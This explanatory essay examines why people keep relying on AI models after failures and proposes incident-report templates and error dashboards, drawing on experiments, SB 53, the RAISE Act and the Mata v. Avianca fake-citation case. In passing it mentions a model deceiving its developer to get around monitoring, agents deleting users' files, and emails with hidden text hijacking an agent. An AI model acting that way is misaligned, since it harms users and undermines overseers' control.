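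Claims that a fault has been fixed may work in a similar way. After a robot's detour, Wagner and colleagues tested messages such as "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." In Wagner's slides, trust was about 23% when a trust-repair message came early and about 70% when it came late, close to the decision. The timing should have made little difference to anyone judging whether the fault was really fixed, so the gap suggests that people were responding to whatever they had heard last.

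Repeated failures are harder to excuse. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) found that trust stayed high among people who saw a robot make two errors or fewer and tended to be lower among those who saw five or more. But ordinary learning would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that people excused the first errors. A better test is to repeat the failed task on the current version of the model while the user watches. If she dismissed the first failure as an exception, a second should lower her belief more than it would for someone who had already counted the first.

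### Learning less from bad outcomes

People might also give failures less weight without having any reason to. Those who suggest this often have in mind studies like *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, published in eLife. In its main experiment, 204 participants repeatedly chose between pairs of slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants never saw the true result, only a report of it from one of three computerized sources, which they knew beforehand were accurate 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

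The researchers estimated how much each report changed a person's odds of choosing the same machine again.

| How often the source told the truth | A report of a win multiplied the odds by | A report of no win divided the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.0 |

*Converted from the average log-odds estimates in* Disinformation elicits learning biases.

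People learned more from good reports than from bad ones, whatever the source. When the source sometimes lied, the effect of bad reports was too small to distinguish from zero. An ideal Bayesian learner would have given bad reports more weight than good ones. But some people repeat their choices whatever happens, which can look like learning only from good reports. When the researchers simulated people who repeated choices but had no bias, they got the same general pattern, though with a smaller difference between reliable and unreliable sources. At least part of the apparent bias may therefore be repetition.

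If the result carries over to AI advice, the closest parallel to an AI model is the slot machine. Participants were learning about machines they had chosen themselves, much as a user picks a model, hears how the work turned out and decides whether to pick it again. They didn't have to learn how reliable the lying source was, because they had been told. That source is more like a rumour about the model's work, or the model's own report that it has finished the job.

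If this reading of the study is right, people should discount failures more when they chose the model than when someone assigned it to them, and they should mostly ignore bad reports from sources they don't trust. The first prediction could explain why reliance usually falls clearly in experiments that reveal a model's errors, since the experimenter usually picks the model. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An evaluator could let half of users choose between two models, randomly assign one of the same two models to each of the others, and compare how far each group's belief in the model falls after the same failure.

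### Checking that seems to cost too much

A user whose belief in the model has fallen may still find that checking isn't worth the trouble. Unlike with the other causes, her behaviour should then respond to the price of a check. If she is 88% sure an answer is right, and an error would cost her $50, she is right not to spend $10 checking it. If a better tool cuts the price to $5, the level of belief below which checking is worthwhile rises from 80% to 90%, and she should start checking.

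In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Their own information was hardly less precise as a result, so the extra effort would have helped them little.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was wrong half the time, and used a browser extension to record which other pages they opened. Although each question had a web search button beside it, people checked no more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and those who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results, which helps explain why searching helped so little. Users who have found that checking rarely helps may be right to skip it, even after a failure.

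### Having no alternative, or having to comply

People can act on a failure only if they have an alternative. Wagner's virtual office shows the importance of having one, as some participants also saw a crowd running towards a different exit.

| | Followed a robot with no mistakes | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | under 12% |

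A mistake by the robot reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points when it was the only guide, and by at least 33 when they could follow a crowd instead. The mistake halved the odds of following the robot in the first case and cut them about sixfold in the second, so different starting percentages don't fully explain the gap. The crowd was also evidence that the other exit was the right one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having an alternative. Still, an evaluator who tested only without the crowd would have concluded that people were fairly forgiving of failure.

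Pressure can keep people compliant even when they suspect something is wrong. Wagner's slides describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. Fifteen of them said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of those 15 had let it in anyway.

Employers can put much stronger pressure on people than a robot at a door can, by requiring staff to use a model or setting deadlines that assume they will. Laboratory experiments can't reproduce that pressure well. The closest they come is a volunteer who follows a robot because she thinks the experiment requires it. A workplace study could compare tasks where people must use the model with similar tasks where they can choose. If a failure reduces use only where use is optional, the requirement probably explains why people kept using the model on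 the other tasks.

### Using the model out of habit

When using the model is a habit, the situation prompts the user to act, and she never considers whether to rely on the model. She may tell an interviewer that it is unreliable and accept its next answer a minute later.

Yazan and colleagues found very stable checking behaviour. Of their 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page on all six questions and 63 did so on none. Differences between people explained far more of the variation than differences between questions, and people with higher general trust in chatbots checked less. But this stability need not come from habit, because someone who always finds checking tedious, or always trusts chatbots, will also behave the same way six times in a row. Participants also did not learn which answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether either group would have changed its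 behaviour after a failure.

Interrupting the routine helps separate habit from the other causes. The evaluator could require a random half of users to choose between "accept" and "check" before they see each answer, while keeping the effort of checking the same. Users should now check more if the failure had already lowered their belief in the model's reliability and only routine kept them from acting on it, while those who had judged that checking wasn't worth the effort should go on choosing "accept".

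### Why surveys and usage logs can't identify the cause

Trust may fall while use rises because people keep using a model that has disappointed them, but the same pattern can appear when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 developers use a coding agent in the first year, and 36 of those users trust it. In the second year, management asks everyone to adopt the agent, and 20 developers who don't trust it start using it. Use rises from 60% to 80% of developers, and the share of users who trust the agent falls from 60% to 45%, although the original users trust it as much as before.

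Following the same people over time avoids this problem but leaves others. Their tasks change, the model improves, and the people it failed most badly may stop using it and disappear from the log. The meaning of an action can also change. For example, experienced users of an agent might approve more of its actions automatically while interrupting it more often. A researcher could conclude that they had become complacent by looking only at the approvals, or wary by looking only at the interruptions. They may instead have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

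Evaluators can use logs and surveys to find the tasks on which people keep relying on a model after it fails. To learn why, they have to change one possible cause at a time for a random group of users.

### Ask about the next answer first

Evaluators can start by asking users who noticed the failure, "Out of the next 20 answers like this one, how many do you expect to be right?" They can ask the same question of similar users who were randomly assigned not to see it. If the two groups give the same number, evaluators can check for self-blame, excuses or biased learning. If the users who noticed the failure give a lower number but use the model just as much, evaluators can check the time, effort or money it would take to change, the available alternatives and habit.

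The next step is to ask, "Why did it go wrong, and what would you have to do differently to avoid relying on it next time?" The answers suggest which comparison to run, but they can't replace the comparison, because people describe their own behaviour poorly. In the experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, 47% of participants reported choosing the robot's guidance after the emergency began, but only about 31% ended up in the corridor it had pointed to.

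| What the user tells you | Comparison to run next | Remedy if the comparison confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| "I worded it badly" | Attribute the same failure to a skilled user's prompt | Staged failures that use good prompts |
| "It was a one-off" or "They've fixed it" | Repeat the failed task on the current version | Incident reports that state whether the fault persists, or a dashboard of errors by task and version |
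| No reason, and her belief didn't fall | Let some users choose the model and assign it to others | Feedback from a source she trusts, covering the whole record |
| "Checking takes too long" | Make checking cheaper for a random half | Faster checks, or a dashboard that shows which outputs need them |
| "I have nothing else" or "I'm expected to use it" | Offer a random half a real alternative, or make use optional | A usable alternative or a change in the employer's rules |
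| "I didn't think about it" | Make a random half choose between accepting and checking | A change in the default |

There may be more than one cause, and a remedy for one can appear to fail because another remains. For example, a user who learns that a fault persists may still have no time to check for it. When several answers are common, two changes are worth testing together, with some users getting both, some getting one and some getting neither. The groups need to be fairly large, with about 170 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in checking from 50% to 65%.

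## Write incident reports that change how people use a model

Users who dismiss a failure as a one-off, or assume that the developer has fixed it, need to know how often it happens and whether it still does. A good incident report (a published or filed account of a particular failure) would include both facts. But users will never see most of the reports that the law now requires, and the stories they do see usually omit both.

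### Mandatory reports go to officials

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definitions in LegiScan's *Bill Text* cover only rare and severe events, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Lemkin's deleted database and Baude's lost lecture notes would not qualify.

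The law requires reports to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't require advice on what users should do. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but they can't obtain anyone else's through a records request. Legislators and the governor may see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated, so users probably won't be able to tell which model failed.

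New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day and cuts the deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report the same four items to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, and must include the root cause and their response, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Those details would probably be more useful to users, but these reports too go to the authorities rather than to users.

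Anybody can search the AI Incident Database, whose entry numbers exceed 1,690. The entries include people misusing systems as well as systems failing. Incident 1697, for example, is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published cases of their own models misbehaving. Most users will probably hear of these through a news story, if at all. A case can matter a great deal to a regulator even if it gives ordinary users nothing to do differently. But a developer, unlike a regulator, can put a notice inside the product, where people will see it just before they repeat the task that went wrong.

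### Fake citations kept coming after *Mata v. Avianca*

Court filings are the closest thing to a field test of whether publicizing an AI failure changes how people use the model. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and submitted a filing that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The programmer Willison (2025) recalled hoping at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake.

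Many lawyers have since made the same mistake. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI model made up, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 116 cases in May 2025 and 712 by December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

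The number of people using AI for legal work rose too, so the publicity did not necessarily fail. LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025) reports a national survey of lawyers in private practice, and the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports a later survey in a single state. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, and The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* gives their results by year.

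| Year | US cases in the database involving a lawyer | Lawyers who use AI | Sampled complaints with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14 | 30% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 207 | no figure | 10.5% |
| 2026 | 361 (to October) | 62% (Texas only) | 18.0% (early in the year) |

The number of cases in the database is roughly the product of four things:

cases = N × u × e × d

Here N is the number of filings, u is the share that people prepare with AI, e is the share of those that contain a false citation, and d is the share of those false citations that a court writes about and Charlotin then finds. Publicity about *Mata* was supposed to lower e. Suppose there are a million filings a year, and the publicity halves e from 0.4% to 0.2%. If u rises from 5% to 20% over the same period and d from 10% to 40%, the count still rises eightfold, from 20 to 160.

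Detection of fake citations has almost certainly improved. Opposing lawyers often spot the fakes, and they now know to look for them. ABA Journal describes a new category of software that checks citations. But finding the decisions afterwards is still haphazard. In early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. If that tracker is Charlotin's, more than 200 of the cases he has added since last December are older decisions that were found late.

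Newer models may also have made citations harder to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that they put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases, which take more work to verify. A lawyer who is as careful as she was in 2023 could therefore file more false citations today.

But cases involving American lawyers rose 26-fold between 2024 and October 2026, while the share of Texas lawyers using AI only doubled. If lawyers' error rate stayed the same, heavier use by each lawyer and better detection would have to account for a further 12-fold rise, and for more if the error rate fell. This is possible, since a lawyer who tried ChatGPT once in 2024 may use it every day now. Publicity didn't contain the problem, but we don't know whether it made each AI-assisted filing safer.

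The rise in use isn't evidence of failure either, because a lawyer who learned the right lesson from reading about *Mata* could keep using AI and look up every case it cites.

To measure e directly, researchers would have to sample filings at random each year, identify those with AI-written text and check every citation in them. Shah and Levy have shown that the first two steps are feasible. To measure the effect of a report, a court could email it to a random half of the lawyers who file there, then check the next filing from every lawyer in both halves. If 2% of filings normally contain a false citation, the court would need about 2,300 filings in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. This would measure only the effect of one more report after three years of headlines, not the effect of the headlines themselves.

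### Ten failures out of how many?

Suppose a developer announces that its agent deleted customers' files ten times last month while tidying their folders. If it tidied 1,000 folders, the failure rate is 1%. If it tidied a million, the rate is 0.001%. Say that losing the files would cost a user $500 and that backing them up first costs $1 of her time. Her expected loss without a backup is $5 per task at the higher rate and half a cent at the lower one, so she should make the backup only at the higher rate.

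The missing denominator can even change whether her confidence should rise or fall. Suppose she starts 99.5% confident that the agent will do the job properly, with a prior strength of 200.

| What she learns | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ten failures, which she counts as ten new observations | 94.8% |
| Ten failures in 1,000 tasks | 99.1% |
| Ten failures in a million tasks | 99.999% |

*Calculated with the Beta-Binomial rule, on the assumption that other people's tasks resemble hers.*

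In the last row, the report of ten deletions is good news, but a user who hears only about the deletions will probably become more cautious when she has reason to be less so.

Even a very large number can be hard to act on. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. This figure counts people in distress, but a parent deciding whether a teenager should use the chatbot would want to know the share of such conversations in which it responded badly.

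Comparisons between groups also need denominators. Among the American lawyers' cases that name a tool, Vaquill counts about 57 that mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 that mention Claude. ChatGPT is also the tool that lawyers use most (63% of the Texas lawyers who use AI use it), so its popularity alone may explain the gap. In a British collection, 64% of the entries concern people representing themselves and 18% concern lawyers, but Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors.

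A developer can often estimate the denominator by counting tasks of the same kind in its logs for the same period. It should also say how it found the failures. If it relied on complaints, and users notice only 30% of such errors, then 12 complaints in 60,000 tasks imply about 40 failures, or one in 1,500 tasks rather than one in 5,000. If nobody knows the number of tasks, the report should say so and give a failure rate from testing if there is one.

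### What to put in the report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven things that the designers of such a system have to settle, starting with the policy goal. If the goal is to change what users do, every field in a report should help the reader make a decision.

| Field | What to write | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The job the person gave the model, in everyday words | Readers can see whether they do the same kind of work |
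| Conditions | The tools, permissions and checks in place when it failed | Readers are less likely to dismiss the failure as a freak or to apply it to everything |
| Model version | The exact name and the date of use | Evidence about an old version counts for less |
| Rate | Failures found, tasks examined and the method of finding them | The rate determines whether a precaution is worth its cost |
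| Whether fixed | Yes, no or partly, with the test that supports the answer | Many readers will otherwise assume that the developer has fixed it |
| What to do now | One specific action and how long it takes | A reader may believe the report and still not know what to change |

The fifth field is the easiest to get wrong. If a fault occurs in one task out of 100, a developer that changes nothing and reruns the task 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure. About 300 runs would bring that chance down to 5%. "We could not reproduce the problem" is therefore weak evidence of a fix unless the report gives the number of attempts.

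Charlotin's entry on *Mata v. Avianca* covers who used ChatGPT, which decisions were fake, how the lawyers behaved when challenged and what the judge did, which suits a reader who wants to know how courts punish lawyers. To show what the template adds, the version below is written for a lawyer who is about to ask a chatbot for precedents. It takes the facts of the case from Charlotin's entry and the test results from Demir's review of earlier work.

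| Field | *Mata v. Avianca*, rewritten for users |
|---|---|
| Task | Finding federal court decisions to support a brief in an injury case |
| Conditions | The lawyers had limited access to a legal database. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. |
| Model version | ChatGPT, before June 2023. The entry does not record the version. |
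| Rate | At least six invented decisions in one filing. Nobody knows how many similar requests went well. In later tests, general-purpose models gave false or unsupported answers to at least 58% of legal questions, and specialized legal tools to 17% to 33%. |
| Whether fixed | No. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. |
| What to do now | Open every cited decision in a legal database and read the passage you rely on. Allow about five minutes for each. Do not ask the chatbot whether a decision is real. |

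The five-minute figure is a guess, and a real report should measure the time. The instruction to read the passage comes from later cases. In 933 of the 2,203 matters in the tracker that Demir cites, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support, and a lawyer who checked only that the decision existed would have missed the problem. The warning against asking the chatbot comes from *Mata*, and a reader could easily miss it in a story about a fine.

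The template is a proposal, so an evaluator should test it before relying on it. She could show each lawyer either a news story about *Mata*, the same story with the rate added, or the full template. She could then give them all a draft brief with two false citations among ten, and record how many of the ten decisions each lawyer opens. With about 160 lawyers in each group, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who open all ten. Asking the lawyers how worried they feel would be quicker, but the news story might well worry them most.

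### What publishing a failure can cost

People who learn that one system failed may stop trusting unrelated ones. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalize more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. Biswas and colleagues describe two related experiments. In one, by Richardson and colleagues, people worked with several algorithms, and a poor performance by one made them less willing to use unrelated ones, which the researchers called the "one bad apple" effect. In the other, by Manoli and colleagues, people who had watched one AI system do harm extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more strongly than they did with human agents.

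Distrusting other AI tools after one fails is sometimes reasonable. Lawyers who thought *Mata* was only about ChatGPT and switched to a legal product were still at risk. Of the 117 American lawyers' cases that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name a legal product. In one of them, *Farris*, the court said that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." A report on invented citations should therefore say that other chatbots have the same fault, and which uses the fault doesn't affect, such as correcting the grammar of a brief. An evaluator can measure excessive distrust by offering people who have read the report an unrelated AI tool with a good record and counting how many refuse it.

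Printing the false output can spread it. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its full text, with links to other fake cases, according to the UNC Law Library. Within days they replaced the text with an image that nobody could search or link to. By June 2026 only one other court had cited the fake decision, to warn about such cases, so the damage was small. Publishing the false output only as an image would have avoided this damage.

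Readers may also tire of reports. The court cases don't measure this, but Charlotin's count of them rose from 1,455 on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, or about five new cases a day. Hardly any lawyer will read them all, and one who did would learn little from the two-hundredth about what to do. A developer could send users only reports about tasks they perform, and send a new one only when the failure rate, the fix or the advice has changed.

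The conditions field could help attackers if it describes how to make a model misbehave. California's law requires officials to leave out of the annual summary any details that would compromise public safety or a developer's cybersecurity. A report for users can usually omit such details and still be useful. If hidden text in an email can hijack an agent, users need to know that the danger arises when the agent reads messages from strangers, but they don't need to see the text. Reports of invented citations don't carry this risk because they describe nothing an attacker could exploit.

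Developers have reason to worry that a plaintiff could quote a candid report in a lawsuit. SB 53 reduces that risk by keeping reports out of public records, but this also keeps them from users. A large developer that fails to report one of the gravest incidents faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law doesn't require it to report ordinary failures.

Comparing published failure counts puts the most open developers at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each handle a million similar tasks. One investigates thoroughly, finds 20 failures and publishes all of them. The other has 60 failures, investigates few of them and publishes three. A reader who compares the totals will choose the worse product. Reporting the number of tasks alongside the failures doesn't help, because both companies would report a million. An outsider could fix this by checking a random sample of each company's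 tasks, so that the published failure rate no longer depends on how hard the company looked.

Courts and regulators can reward candour with lower penalties. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over AI errors and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. Another court said something similar when it suspended two lawyers for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. Regulators could likewise reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports a failure and tells its users what to do about it.

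## Build an error dashboard that lowers reliance where it should

An incident report covers a single failure, so its readers have to guess how far it applies to their own work. An error dashboard shows measured error rates, either overall or for particular kinds of task. Engineers have had such displays for years. *The What-If Tool* (2019), for example, describes an interface where engineers can split a table of a model's performance by any one or two features of the data. Similar figures would benefit ordinary users only if they changed what those users do, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether that happens.

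### A worse figure than people expected made them rely less

The clearest positive result comes from an experiment based on *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 Americans read five transcripts each and pick the truthful contestant in each one. Participants then saw an AI's pick for every transcript and could keep their own or switch. They earned $3 if their final answer was right on one randomly chosen transcript.

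The picks came from GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose each participant's five transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of them (20%, 40% or 60%). Random guessing would average 33%. About half of the participants saw the AI's accuracy just before each final choice, but no participant learned which of its picks were right.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Change in people's accuracy, hidden | Change in people's accuracy, shown |
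|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | -5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | -2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

*Switches are a share of all transcripts, including those on which the person and the AI already agreed. From Bhattacharya and colleagues.*

Showing people the figure reduced how often they switched to the 20% advisor by more than a third, and to the 40% advisor by more than a quarter. It made no clear difference for the 60% advisor. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people rewarded good records and ignored bad ones.

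People's expectations explain much of the pattern. Those who saw no figure guessed on average that the AI had got three of the five transcripts right, whichever advisor they had. A separate group, who were asked before seeing any of the AI's picks and paid for accurate guesses, gave the same answer. A figure of 60% therefore matched what people already expected, while 40% and 20% were much worse. No advisor did better than expected, so the experiment can't show whether a figure above expectations would have raised reliance as much as the low figures reduced it.

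People also responded too weakly to the worst accuracy figure. Switching fell by 8 points when the AI was 40 points less accurate than expected, barely more than the 7-point fall when it was 20 points less accurate. When the AI was right 20% of the time, each contestant it had not picked was on average twice as likely as its pick to be the truthful one, but people who knew its accuracy still switched to its pick in 14% of transcripts.

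The benefit to accuracy is less certain than the change in reliance. With the 20% advisor, both groups ended up about equally accurate (26% with the figure hidden and 25% with it shown). Disclosure looks helpful because the group that didn't see the figure fell from about 31%, while the group that saw it started at about 25% and stayed there. Part of that difference could be chance, because the first group happened to start with more right answers to lose. The figure also described the same transcripts that people were judging, whereas a real dashboard can only report how the model did on other cases.

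### Some figures changed almost nothing

In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people each looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most humans.

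Afterwards, the informed group put the AI's overall accuracy at 68% and the others put it at 67%. The informed group thought "Over 21" advice was more accurate, by 5.8 points, but they revised their estimates much as the others did and ended up no more accurate. People could have gained a lot from the advice. Their estimates were on the right side of 50% in 62% of cases before the advice and 66% after it, compared with 76% for the AI. They left their estimates unchanged four times out of five.

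The figure may have had little effect because it was only nine points better than what uninformed people believed. It was also hard to apply. In every round, the informed group saw that the AI correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. Its "Over 21" advice was right 73% of the time and its "Under 21" advice 80% of the time, because it called 30% of the younger people over 21. But the figures people saw made "Over 21" sound like the more reliable advice. A dashboard should show how often each kind of answer is right, because people need to know that when deciding whether to accept one. Better wording might not have been enough, though, since a pilot that gave the accuracy of each kind of advice found no difference either.

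Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a display closer to a dashboard. They asked 108 people to choose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, 20 times. Each time, people chose alone, then again after seeing an AI's suggestion, then a third time with one of six aids. Eighteen of them got a graph comparing the AI's past results with their own. The graph didn't make people better at accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, and they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. The paper's abstract lists the graph among the aids that improved accuracy, but chance could explain the gain (p = 0.092). A group of 18 is also too small to rule out a useful effect. Showing the AI's confidence in each suggestion did improve people's reliance, perhaps because it helped them distinguish between suggestions, which a record of past performance can't do.

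If a warning that an AI can be wrong gives no error rate, people have to guess one. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone missions, the first in a laboratory with 135 people and the second online with 423. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one of them was marked. A robot that had been introduced as fallible then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Accuracy fell from 72% before the robot gave its opinion to 54% after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second.

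A robot is "fallible" whether it is wrong one time in 100 or half the time. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, received no feedback, and, in the second experiment, rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who expected it to be right 70% of the time had good reason to defer to it. An error rate of 50% would have given them a reason not to, but the researchers didn't test whether showing participants an error rate would have helped.

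### Labels helped people choose a system, but not decide whether to use one

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about possible skin cancers, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, people could answer alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems, then learned whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some groups knew nothing about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label on each. A third of the bad systems had the same high label as the good ones, to mimic models that do well on a benchmark but badly in use.

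| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high label | Chance that one of those gives a right answer | Extra right answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8, of which 1 is bad | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6, of which 2 are bad | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4, of which 3 are bad | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

*Calculated from the design and earnings in Erlei and colleagues.*

The labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid bad systems when they did. When nine out of ten systems were bad, even a system with a high label was likely to be less accurate than the person's own judgment, which the researchers expected to be right about 55% of the time. Many people still delegated. An employee often has only one model, so a dashboard's error figure can help her only if it leads her to change when she uses the model or when she checks its work.

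Another 30 people were also shown which systems had good training data, so they could be certain when a system was good. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions. People can therefore rely too little on a system despite seeing a good figure for it, and not only too much despite seeing a bad one.

### Choose slices that users can recognize

A slice is a group of tasks that share some feature, such as invoices from abroad. Suppose a model labels 95% of a company's invoices correctly but only 60% of the foreign ones. If 100 of every 1,000 invoices are foreign, the model mislabels 40 of those and only 10 of the other 900, so it is right on about 99% of domestic invoices.

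The clerk described at the start needs two minutes to check a label and ten to fix a wrong one later, so she should check whenever more than 20% of labels are likely to be wrong.

| What she checks | Minutes checking | Minutes fixing missed errors | Total per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Everything | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A random tenth | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Foreign invoices only | 200 | 100 | 300 |

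*Assumes that each check finds and corrects any error.*

If she knows only the 95% figure, she is right to check nothing. A dashboard that made her more suspicious in general, so that she checked a random tenth of the labels, would waste her time. The figure for foreign invoices lets her catch four fifths of the errors by checking a tenth of the labels.

A useful slice has a feature that the user can see before she knows whether the answer is right, such as "foreign invoices" rather than "invoices that confuse the model". Complaints, incident reports and the suspicions of experienced staff are good places to start. Software can also search for groups with many errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) showed 15 users 40 groups that two such programs had found, and asked them to work out where an image-recognition model was failing. The programs helped somewhat more than a simple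 baseline, but users still struggled to form hypotheses, so somebody should confirm each suspected weakness on new cases.

### Label a sample and show the interval

Next, the evaluator draws outputs at random and has somebody who knows the right answers label each one as right or wrong. Suppose she labels 50 invoices and finds three errors. The observed error rate is 6%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much. If e is the observed error rate and n the number of outputs, the interval runs between the two values of

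(e + z²/2n ± z√(e(1 - e)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Here e is 0.06 and n is 50, so the formula becomes (0.098 ± 0.076)/1.077, which gives about 2% to 16%. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler formula in many textbooks would give -1% to 13%, which includes negative error rates that are impossible.

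Whether 50 labels are enough depends on the decision. The clerk's cutoff is 20%, and the whole interval is below it, so she can leave invoices in general unchecked. But if a late correction took 40 minutes instead of 10, the cutoff would be 5%, which is inside the interval, so 50 labels would not be enough. At an observed error rate of 6%, the evaluator would need about 1,800 labels before the whole interval was above 5%.

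The sample of 50 also provides almost no information about the error rate on foreign invoices, because only about five of them would be foreign. Two errors in five gives an interval of 12% to 77%, so the evaluator should sample each slice separately. If she labels 50 foreign invoices and finds 20 errors, the interval is 28% to 54%, clearly above the clerk's cutoff.

*FreaAI* (2021), which describes a program that searches for weak slices, gives a similar example. A model was right on 77% of all cases but on only 14 of the 21 in one slice. Chance could explain that gap (p = 0.19), but the same success rate on 42 cases would have been harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04).

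When slices are sampled separately, the error rate in the combined sample can differ greatly from the rate across real invoices. If the evaluator finds 20 errors in 50 foreign invoices and one in 50 domestic ones, 21% of her sample is wrong, but weighting the two rates by their share of real invoices gives 5.8%. Testing many slices can also make one look worse than it is by chance. Among 20 slices with the same true error rate, about one will have a 95% interval that misses that rate. A fresh sample from the worst-looking slice will show whether the weakness is real.

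### Put the figure beside the decision

A dashboard on a separate page helps only people who remember to open it. Bhattacharya and colleagues showed people the AI's accuracy right before each final choice, which may be one reason it affected them. Showing it even earlier could work better. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which an algorithm's warnings about game-show contestants helped people more when shown before the video than after it.

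For the clerk, the display could appear whenever she opens a foreign invoice:

| Foreign invoices | |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20 of 50 tested (likely range 28% to 54%) |
| Tested on | Version 3, November 2026 |
| What to do | Check the label before you accept it (about two minutes) |

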